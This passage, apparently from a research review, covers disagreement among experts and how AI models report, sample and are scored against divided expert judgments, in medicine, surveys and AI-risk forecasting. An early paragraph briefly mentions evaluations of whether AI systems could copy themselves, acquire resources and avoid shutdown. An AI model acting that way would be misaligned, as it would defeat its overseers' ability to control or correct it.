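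At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The discussion did not cause all of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. When the researchers asked participants for the best arguments on each side, each group described the other's position much as its holders did. Some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people may be able to summarize an argument without understanding it deeply. But it is hard to believe that clearer explanations would have closed the gap between 0.12% and 20%.

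By the participants' own estimates, facts that people could learn by 2030 would not narrow the gap much either. The question expected to narrow it most was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers illustrate this with a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. If evaluators did not find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Averaged over both possibilities, the gap would be about 21.5 points, only 5% smaller than before.

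The two groups seem to have started from different theories of how the world works. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be difficult. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups also disagreed about which evidence to trust, so new facts can't easily settle the dispute. The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems.

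This is probably the clearest example here of a split that survives discussion, but it is weak evidence about expert opinion as a whole. The researchers chose people because they strongly disagreed, and the forecasts date from shortly after the release of GPT-4. Other adversarial collaborations have had more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theories but often came to better understand where each applied.

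The disagreement about AI was also much smaller when Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to do severe harm at any time in the next thousand years, including by halving the population or making most people miserable. The median skeptic said 30% and the median concerned participant said 40%. The groups disagreed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. A model that reported only the estimates for 2100 would describe that split accurately, but a user could easily conclude that the skeptics thought AI was safe.

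## Whether models can report a split and people can use it

Suppose the six-to-four split over the mole is irreducible, and the surgeon wants to know about it. No hospital will have ten pathologists read every slide, so a model would have to predict how they would split. The surgeon could ask a language model for a diagnosis ten times and count the answers, or ask it once how ten pathologists would vote. Counting answers works very badly. Asking directly works better, although most of the evidence comes from surveys of the general public. Even an accurate report is useful only if it improves the surgeon's decision, and the results of experiments with readers are not very encouraging on that point.

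### Asking one model ten times

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that serve different values. In one, a doctor must choose between keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital by force, to protect them from harm, and respecting their freedom to leave. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

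Twenty-five US physicians then each recommended one option per case. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The researchers gave the same cases to 12 language models, ten times each, and told the models to answer as an experienced physician would.

To measure how divided a set of answers is, the researchers used entropy. If a fraction p of the answers favors one option, the entropy is

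−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. A nine-to-one split gives 0.47, and a six-to-four split gives 0.97. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a vote of 18 to 7. Eleven of the 12 models had a median of zero, meaning each gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 did so on at least three quarters of them.

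The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians most. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' entropy would be 1 if both ranked the cases in the same order, and about 0 if the rankings were unrelated. Across the 12 models, it averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. This is partly unavoidable, because when a model never changes its answer on most cases, its entropy can't be used to tell which of those cases are harder.

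The comparison is also a little unfair to the models. The physicians' entropy measures differences between 25 people who each answered once, while a model's entropy measures variation across repeated answers from one model. A physician who faced the same dilemma ten times might also give ten identical answers, and a consistent recommendation isn't a fault. But a user who gets the same answer ten times may wrongly conclude that doctors agree.

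Rewording the question doesn't help much. When Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the value-related parts of the cases, three leading models changed their recommendations less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results on a different task. Six experts identified the main values that people expressed in 12 long interviews, and four open models did the same under eight combinations of prompt and text length. The best model's variation correlated with the experts' disagreement at 0.46, which is only moderate and comes from a small number of interviews.

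Readers may learn more from a model's reasons than from its choice. The explanations in VALUEPRISM mentioned 86% of the relevant values on average, with the two sides counted equally. A patient who read them would usually learn that the decision involved a conflict, but not how many doctors would choose each option.

Asking models from several companies may also reveal a dispute that doesn't show in one model's answers. The 12 models differed in their apparent priorities about as much as the physicians did. GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and two others gave the patient's autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These estimates are rough because they depend on which values each option was labeled as serving. When other physicians relabeled the options, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. There is also no reason to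 expect a dozen commercial models to divide in the same proportions as doctors.

The problem extends beyond ethical dilemmas to medical advice. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models and physicians gave high priority to services such as diet and exercise advice. The two matched on 94% of items where physicians had a strong consensus, but on only 21% of those where the consensus was moderate. Models therefore seem to reproduce medical opinion much less accurately when physicians are divided.

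### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, help explain why repeated questions reveal so little. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution in one call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

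The failure happens before the software draws an answer. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the software converts the scores to probabilities and picks a word at random. If the best word's score is higher than the second best's by g, the odds in favor of the best word are

e^(g/T) to 1

where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random when it is higher. On some of the tests, g was more than 14. At the usual temperature of 1, that makes the odds over a million to one. At 2, the highest temperature that OpenAI allows, the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. A 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

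Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to see how much this matters for real opinions. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose the true split on our mole is 60% melanoma and 40% benign. A model that always says "melanoma" has a distance of (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4. A model that estimates 70% melanoma and 30% benign has a distance of 0.1.

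A common way to simulate a survey is to have the model play many invented respondents and pool their answers. With 100 respondents per question, the pooled answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking GPT-4o to estimate the whole distribution in one call reduced the distance to 0.22. Matching the invented respondents to the real ones in age, income, party and other traits did not help. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's one-call estimates were worst, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers.

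An error of 0.22 is still large. For the mole, it would be like reporting that 82% of pathologists favor melanoma when only 60% do.

Newer models have the same problem. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models on five simple distributions. When the models gave one answer per call, the distance was above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 tests. When they listed 20 draws in a single answer, it was never above 0.05. The severity varied by model. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%. The models didn't need to know anyone's opinions for these tests, because the prompt stated the distribution.

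Two other results suggest that more advanced models have not overcome this. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, with an equal chance for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each chose one of the servers only about 0.1% of the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes on a set of graph-coloring problems that have many correct solutions, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different solutions on average.

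Models' best descriptions of real opinions have become more accurate. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 Pew questions about the economy, each with four possible answers. Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions were an average distance of 0.142 from the actual results, compared with 0.271 for a guess that all four answers were equally popular. The survey dates from 2019, so the model may have seen its results in training.

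The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to cause much of the sampling error. Jang and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2, an open model, from each stage of this training and found that average sampling error rose at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that raw models were better at imitating a varied population, while most finished assistants were better at describing one. A likely reason is that the training rewards each good answer separately and does not check whether many answers together have the right proportions.

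Developers can train a model directly to give answers in the right proportions. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had a small model answer the same question 64 times and rewarded the answers that were rarer than they should have been. On new questions of the kinds used in training, this removed 80% to 92% of the error that exceeded what chance alone would cause. The untrained model's written probabilities for each outcome were as inaccurate as its samples, so the advantage of describing over sampling may depend on how capable the model is.

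Asking a model to imagine individual experts could add another distortion. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, greatly exaggerate how much a person's background determines their opinions. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. A model simulating pathologists from two schools might therefore make the schools look far more opposed than they are.

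Most of this research concerns public opinion, which models can learn about from large amounts of published survey data. Expert judgments of particular cases are much rarer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest large test. It compared models' predictions with the labels that several people had given to online posts and chatbot replies. On the items that divided people most, asking a model what proportion of people would choose a label did better than sampling ten answers from it in 98% of comparisons.

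On the same items, models trained to reason through problems with one correct answer did better than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. This is a concern because leading models now commonly reason this way, although the models tested are from early 2025. *Beyond Averages* (2026) also found that explicit reasoning narrowed the range of simulated survey answers, apparently because it committed the model to one justification.

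The results are less encouraging for real experts. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce survey results from security experts. Each model gave nearly the same distribution every time, but the proportions didn't match the experts'. Asking a model for a distribution is therefore better than counting its answers, but a stable distribution can still be wrong. Someone has to check it against the votes of real experts before a surgeon relies on it.

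### Predicting disagreement from the case

A simpler goal is to predict which cases experts will disagree about, without estimating the exact split. A hospital could use such predictions to decide which slides need a second reader.

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina. Doctors grade these on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. On more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

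The best model predicted disagreement with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.78. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image that doctors disagreed about than to a random image that they agreed about, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.78, the model ranks 22 out of 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

Raghu and colleagues showed that the usual approach, training a model to predict the doctors' grades and treating a wide spread in its predictions as a sign of disagreement, can mislead when the doctors have information the model lacks. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories, and every doctor says "disease" for one and "healthy" for the other. A model given only the photographs will predict that half of the doctors say "disease" for each patient, which looks like the greatest possible disagreement,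 although the doctors agreed about both patients. Training a model on the amount of disagreement avoids this error. In the retina study, it raised the AUC slightly, from at most 0.77 to 0.78.

Predictions were much worse for HealthBench, a collection of physician-graded AI medical answers. Borgohain and Mariathas reached an AUC of only 0.58 using simple features such as answer length and the number of physicians grading. Numerical summaries of the full text's meaning did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.485. They also reached 0.69, but they used the verdicts of the physicians whose disagreement they were trying to predict, so this was not a real prediction.

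Disagreements over open-ended answers may be harder to predict than disagreements over standard photographs. But part of the difficulty comes from the data, because most HealthBench cases had only two graders. If 60% of all physicians would approve an answer and 40% would not, two randomly chosen physicians will agree 52% of the time, so about half of such cases will look undisputed. Even a model that predicted the profession's split exactly would get a mediocre score. The retinal images also had few grades each, so the small number of graders can't explain the whole difference. The study also used basic methods and didn't test whether a leading language model could predict the disagreements. The 0.58 therefore shows only that the problem is hard for simple methods.

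Larger sets of repeated readings should help. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected interpretations of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists in 71 countries, with 2 to 36 readings per image. They used these readings to train a model that predicts from the image alone where radiologists will disagree with one another and where they will disagree with an AI.

Results from pathology are also promising. In *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025), a model's uncertainty rose with the number of pathologists who dissented from the main diagnosis. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) describes a model that estimates what share of a lung tumor's cells carry the protein PD-L1. Three pathologists' estimates for 114 slides differed from one another by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The pathologists disagreed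 less on the 97 slides that remained after the model set aside the 17 it was least certain about.

A specialized image model might therefore flag our mole as one that pathologists would disagree about. That would be a good reason to ask for another reading, but the surgeon could not learn from the flag how likely the mole is to be melanoma.

### How people respond

Even if the model's report is accurate, the surgeon has to use it well. People sometimes follow an AI too readily, like the physicians whose accuracy fell by 14 percentage points after they saw wrong suggestions. People can also ignore good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers improved their own accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%, so most of them would probably have done better to copy the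 AI every time. Adding explanations barely changed their accuracy (48.8%) but made them more confident.

Stating the model's confidence could in principle correct both mistakes, because people would know when to follow the model and when to rely on themselves. Readers do notice it, but the effect was small in *Show me the evidence* (2026), where people used an AI to check factual claims and rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Without explanations, their ratings averaged 5.87 when the AI was very certain and 5.68 when it was not, a statistically clear difference. Explanations had no effect on confidence or trust.

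It is less clear that this leads to better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. Participants seem to have discounted right and wrong answers alike. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, information about confidence didn't improve decisions because people and the AI did poorly on the same cases.

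Deferral has the same limit, because it helps only when the person who takes over is more accurate than the model on the uncertain cases. When the best experts are split on those same cases, knowing that the model is uncertain may not improve the diagnosis. It could still improve the decision, for instance by showing that the risk of cancer is high enough to justify surgery.

Reports of disagreement also change people's confidence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants judged matters such as a person's income, then saw advice from several AIs. Average confidence in the income task rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when all the AIs agreed and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when at least one dissented. Confidence rose and fell in the same way when participants predicted whether someone would commit another crime.

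Such caution is useful only if disagreement is a sign of error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested what happens when it is not. People judged used cars with the help of an AI whose advice had several parts, based on different kinds of information. The AI was right 75% of the time whether the parts agreed or not, but people still found agreement reassuring. The researchers never told them which answers were correct, so they had no chance to learn otherwise. A surgeon could make the same mistake by treating agreement among six pathologists who all trained under one teacher as six separate pieces of evidence.

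People may also dislike conflict between experts more than uncertainty that the experts share. The psychologist Michael Smithson, who called this "conflict aversion" in 1999, found that people prefer sources that agree on a vague answer to sources that give precise but contradictory ones, and that they consider the contradictory sources less credible. If two pathologists both put the chance of melanoma between 20% and 40%, a patient would probably trust them more than if one said 20% and the other said 40%, although the two pairs of estimates are about equally informative. A model that reports that experts disagree may therefore damage trust in the experts more than one that gives its own probability of 30%.

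This doesn't justify hiding the conflict. If the pathologists disagree about values, a single probability leaves out what the patient most needs to know. But a model can reduce the damage by reporting what the disagreement is about, so that patients don't assume one of the experts is incompetent.

An AI's refusal to answer can affect how people treat its later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared people who considered themselves experts with people who did not. When the AI never abstained, the self-described experts' odds of accepting its advice were a third of the others' odds. When it had sometimes abstained, the two groups' odds were nearly equal, though greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right. It is unclear why the experts behaved differently, because abstention did not detectably change their confidence in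 the AI.

These experiments used different tasks and mostly tested non-professionals, so they can't show which kind of output would be best for a surgeon. But they suggest that a label such as "uncertain" or "disputed" mainly makes people more or less cautious overall. To make better decisions, people also need to learn how often answers with that label are wrong. The experiments that *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reviews support this, since people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence.

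### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence is meant for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

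The constitution is less specific about cases like those in VALUEPRISM. As Chandak and colleagues point out, it instructs models to weigh people's autonomy, protection from harm, individual wellbeing and equal treatment. It doesn't specify how much each should count when they conflict, so two models could both follow it and give a patient opposite advice.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly and to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant. It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

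This ranking is sensible, but it doesn't determine what a model should do about the mole. Under Chow's rule, that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a ranking doesn't specify. The ranking also depends on there being a right answer, and there may not be one when experts disagree about values.

Models seem very willing to choose. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test without telling the models they had to pick an option, about 99% of responses still recommended one. The researchers had written the cases to make the decision hard to put off, so models may choose less often in ordinary conversations.

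## What agreement with experts can and cannot show

A model that chooses between two diagnoses is useful only if it chooses well. Developers usually try to show this by reporting how often the model agrees with experts, for example with a panel on 86% of slides. If the panel were always right, this agreement rate would equal the model's accuracy. Because panels make mistakes, the rate can be well below or well above the model's accuracy.

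### Scores against imperfect labels

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 slides with yes-or-no reference labels for melanoma, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A model is right on 95% of the slides, and its errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. The model and the label are both right on 855 slides. They are both wrong on 5, where they still agree, because only two answers are possible. The model's score is therefore

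0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%

A second model that copies the panel scores 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time. A developer who went by the scores would choose this worse model, which leads by 14 points. Even a perfect model would score only 90% on this test.

The general formula appears in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, where Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. It works equally well for expert labels:

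score = s × accuracy + f × (1 − accuracy)

Here s is the labels' sensitivity, meaning how often they count a right answer as right, and f is their false-positive rate, meaning how often they count a wrong answer as right. Rearranging the formula gives

accuracy = (score − f) / (s − f)

For the first model, s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so its accuracy is (0.86 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 95%. For the model that copies the panel, s and f are both 1, because all of its answers count as right under the labels. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

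So the values of s and f depend on how often the model makes the same mistakes as the panel, as well as on the 10% of labels that are wrong. The model may well share those mistakes if it learned from slides that the same pathologists labeled. If we don't know how often it does, a score of 86% is compatible with any accuracy from 76% to 96%.

A high false-positive rate also shrinks the measured differences between models. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 language models grade the feedback that all 14 had written on 366 faulty computer programs. The judges recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with s at 0.96 and f at 0.75 would give 85.5% to a model that is right half the time and 93.9% to one that is right 90% of the time, reducing a real difference of 40 points to about 8.

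Judges with this weakness can look accurate. Choi and colleagues found that 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts were correct when it graded GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of exam questions. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right nearly as often. They estimate that correcting for Claude's errors would take four times as many human-checked answers as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy directly.

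Estimating s and f requires a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong, and we have no such sample for moles like ours. Some methods try to estimate accuracy without assuming the labels are correct. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), for example, treats a score against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy, but that bound can't hold for a model that copies the panel's mistakes.

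A single score also does not show which mistakes a model makes. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, imagine 100 AI-written medical notes, of which clinicians consider five unsafe. One judge approves all 100 notes, while another catches the five unsafe notes but also rejects five safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, but the first judge finds none of the unsafe ones. A model that reads slides could likewise agree with a panel 95% of the time while missing every melanoma, if melanomas were rare enough.

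### Why disputed cases make everyone look alike

Even without any of these problems, a test made of disputed cases can't distinguish a good model from a poor one. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this by comparing an expert to a biased coin. They assume that if 60% of the panel chose the majority label, another expert would choose it with a probability of 60%, so that expert's expected score on a set of such cases is 60%.

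On 100 slides like our mole, this expert would have only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. Random guessing would average 50%, so a pathologist's years of training would add 10 points on this test, compared with 40 points on slides where nine out of ten experts agree.

Elangovan and colleagues checked the coin-toss model against real readings of 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had independently recorded whether each X-ray showed each of nine findings, and their majority vote was the label. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays. Averaged over the findings, they matched about 95% of the labels when all five labelers had agreed but only 63% when the labelers had split three to two. The model predicts nearly 100% in the first case and 60% in the second.

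The language models' scores changed much less. The clearest example is support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Vote of the five labelers | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

On the X-rays where the labelers all agreed, both models were 26 points less accurate than the radiologists. On those that split the labelers 3 to 2, the gap was only 5 to 7 points. It disappeared when measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed findings and false alarms, with the radiologists at 0.72, Gemini 3 at 0.75 and GPT-5.1 at 0.74. The gap closed because the labels were close to a toss-up, which lowered the radiologists' scores to the models' level, not because the models got better at finding devices.

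Some of the other results are weaker than they look. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's F1 was 0.02 below the radiologists' over all 500 X-rays but 0.35 below on the 162 unanimous ones. Only six of those 162 showed an enlarged heart, so a few missed cases could account for most of the gap. In accuracy, the difference was 7 points on the unanimous X-rays and 3 on the most disputed ones.

Still, the results are a good reason to be suspicious when a developer announces that a model "matches the experts", because the match may only reflect disagreement among the experts. Earlier studies had reported expert-level performance on this same collection of X-rays, with an F1 of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists. Disputed cases can also lead to models being ranked in the wrong order. The older Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on the 3-to-2 cases alone, but worse on the unanimous cases.

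Elangovan and colleagues recommend that developers report results separately for each level of expert agreement whenever the experts' own scores are not high. This requires several labels for each case, because developers cannot learn from a single label whether other experts would have agreed. A senior expert's ruling on a dispute has the same limitation, since a different senior expert might have ruled the other way.

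Abou Mrad and colleagues give similar advice, and also recommend that developers check whether their conclusions change if they use a different defensible set of labels. They describe a study of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The urologists agreed so little that the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were used as labels.

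Reporting scores by level of expert agreement shows whether a model is competent on clear cases. This matters because a model that misses an obvious pacemaker probably shouldn't advise on a difficult mole. But a model could be excellent on clear cases and no better than chance on disputed ones, and its scores on the disputed cases would hardly show it.

### Predicting the consensus

A model can even outscore the people who supplied the labels. GoEmotions is a set of 58,000 online comments whose consensus labels keep any emotion that at least two people chose. Kucharski held out the annotators one at a time and found that most of them matched the consensus poorly. The data set's creators had trained a language model on the consensus labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.46, higher than the scores of 87% of the annotators.

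An F1 of 0.46 is not impressive in itself, and the annotators' task was different from the model's. Each annotator recorded the emotion a comment seemed to express, while the model had learned to predict which emotions would get at least two votes. An annotator who alone chose "gratitude" lost points even if the writer of the comment really was grateful. When the model's creators tested it on other collections of emotional text, it did poorly until they had trained it on many new examples from each one. Kucharski concludes that such a model learns, at best, the rule for combining people's answers. A fairer comparison would have the annotators guess what other people would say.

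The same could happen in pathology. On the international melanoma panel, the most experienced member decided the cases that had no majority. A model trained on those labels could appear more accurate than the other seven pathologists only because it had learned that member's habits.

Sometimes people want to predict the consensus itself, and then a prediction is accurate if it matches the consensus. Kucharski gives the example of LIBOR, an interest rate that was an average of estimates submitted by banks. Traders who wanted to predict LIBOR needed to know what the banks would submit, even if the estimates were poor.

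### Letting raters accept several answers

One way to improve the test is to let experts mark every answer they consider reasonable, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) do in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most tests force each expert to choose one answer, even if the expert thinks two are reasonable.

Suppose that all ten pathologists think a slide could reasonably be called either melanoma or benign. Forced to choose, nine of them write "melanoma" to be safe. One model also rates both answers as reasonable but outputs "benign". A second model rates only "melanoma" as reasonable and outputs that. The usual test marks the first model wrong and the second right, although only the first rated both answers as reasonable, as the pathologists did. If the pathologists and models could mark both answers, the first model would match the panel perfectly.

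Collecting more forced choices doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that forced choices alone aren't enough to work out which answers raters found reasonable, even if the raters never make a careless mistake. Nine votes for "melanoma" could come from nine people who were sure or from nine who were torn. The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per case with such an option was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings without it.

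The earlier version also tested five AI judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 most often gave the raters' most common answer, so the usual method would pick it as the best judge. The data didn't show what share of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. If the share was 20% or less, Claude was the best judge. If it was 30%, Claude agreed with the raters on whether to remove a comment only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for the best judge.

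That gap depends on an assumed number, but the final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The judge selected with the usual method performed up to 31% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues selected using every answer that raters found reasonable.

Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish disagreements that signal a mistake from those that reflect a defensible difference. If two clinicians disagree about whether a medical note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has misread the note. But they may reasonably disagree about whether the note is complete enough. When a disagreement signals a mistake, developers should find out who is right and score the model against that answer. When the difference is defensible, they can only show where the model falls within the range of clinicians' judgments.

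Accepting either name for the mole makes sense if the pathologists disagree only about where the category begins. But a test that accepts both answers can't show which models better predict whether a growth will spread.

### Measuring the model against the experts' own disagreement

Another remedy is to ask whether a model differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, developed a measure of this kind for medical images. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, use a similar one for diagnoses. In its simplest form it is

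average agreement between the model and each expert / average agreement between pairs of experts

A value above 1 means that the model is closer to the average expert than the experts are to one another.

Kopanichuk and colleagues had seven resident physicians and several language models read 360 doctor-patient conversations and list three possible diagnoses for each. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, or better. The researchers also propose a more lenient test, which divides the model's agreement with its closest expert by the agreement between the two experts who agree least. They treat a value above 1 as a sign that the model deserves a place among the experts. This is a very low standard, since one eccentric physician on the panel makes it easy to pass. Even so, two of the models, including Llama 405B, failed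 it on one of two measures.

These ratios are fairer than a raw score because a model no longer looks bad just for working on cases that divide experts. But a high ratio doesn't show that the model is right. If six of ten pathologists call a mole melanoma and four call it benign, about 47% of the possible pairs of pathologists agree. A model that answers "melanoma" agrees with 60% of the pathologists, so its ratio is 0.60 / 0.47, or about 1.29. A model that answers "benign" gets 0.40 / 0.47, or about 0.86. If the mole is in fact benign, the wrong answer scores better than a typical expert and the right answer scores worse.

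Daks and colleagues report that, by their measure, their models outperformed even the best human experts in their data. Models could achieve the same result by reliably giving the most popular answer. In half of the conversations that Kopanichuk and colleagues used, the person playing the patient was acting out a disease chosen in advance. Comparing the models' and physicians' diagnoses with that disease would test accuracy more directly than comparing them with each other.

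### Does expert agreement set a ceiling?

Models can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, although many researchers have assumed they can't. On that assumption, if two pathologists agree on 80% of slides, no model can score above 80%. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of this idea. They found six papers that stated it, some by prominent researchers, but none cited any evidence. A professional literature search service couldn't find a source either, but it found 20 systems that had scored above the supposed limit. One of them detected lies in courtroom testimony, a task on which the human annotators barely agreed.

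To see how this is possible, suppose that on every slide, 70% of experts would give one answer and 30% the other. Two randomly chosen experts would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the more popular answer would agree with a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time. If the two answers are equally common overall, the kappa is 0.16 between experts and 0.40 between the model and an expert.

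Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found much the same in simulations. Two artificial annotators labeled cases with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new cases, the annotators agreed with each other with an average F1 of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.16. The model agreed with them more closely, with an F1 of 0.67 and a kappa of about 0.35, because their random errors largely canceled out in training and because it always gave the label it estimated to be more likely.

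In this first simulation the two annotators followed the same rule, so they could have been one person labeling everything twice. A model can therefore agree with an expert more often than that expert agrees with herself. Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, and the model could still agree with them more often than they agreed with each other.

Elangovan and colleagues are more skeptical of such results. They argue that when experts split 60 to 40, any reader's expected score is about 60%, and that a model could beat the humans by 10 points on 100 cases through luck. But Richie and colleagues repeated their simulation 100 times, and the average difference was far too large to be chance.

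A model may be able to do better than the radiologists on the chest X-rays. Suppose that on every X-ray with a 3-to-2 vote, 75% of all radiologists would favor one answer, and that they judge independently. The panel's majority would then choose the popular answer in 75% of those votes. Another radiologist would match the panel's label 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, close to the observed 63%. A model that always gave the popular answer would match the label 75% of the time without detecting anything the radiologists had missed.

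The ceiling does hold for a model that behaves like one more expert and is just as inconsistent. Models can also fall short of it because they lack information that the experts use. When Richie and colleagues hid from the model a variable that strongly influenced the annotators, its performance fell below the level of the annotators' agreement with each other.

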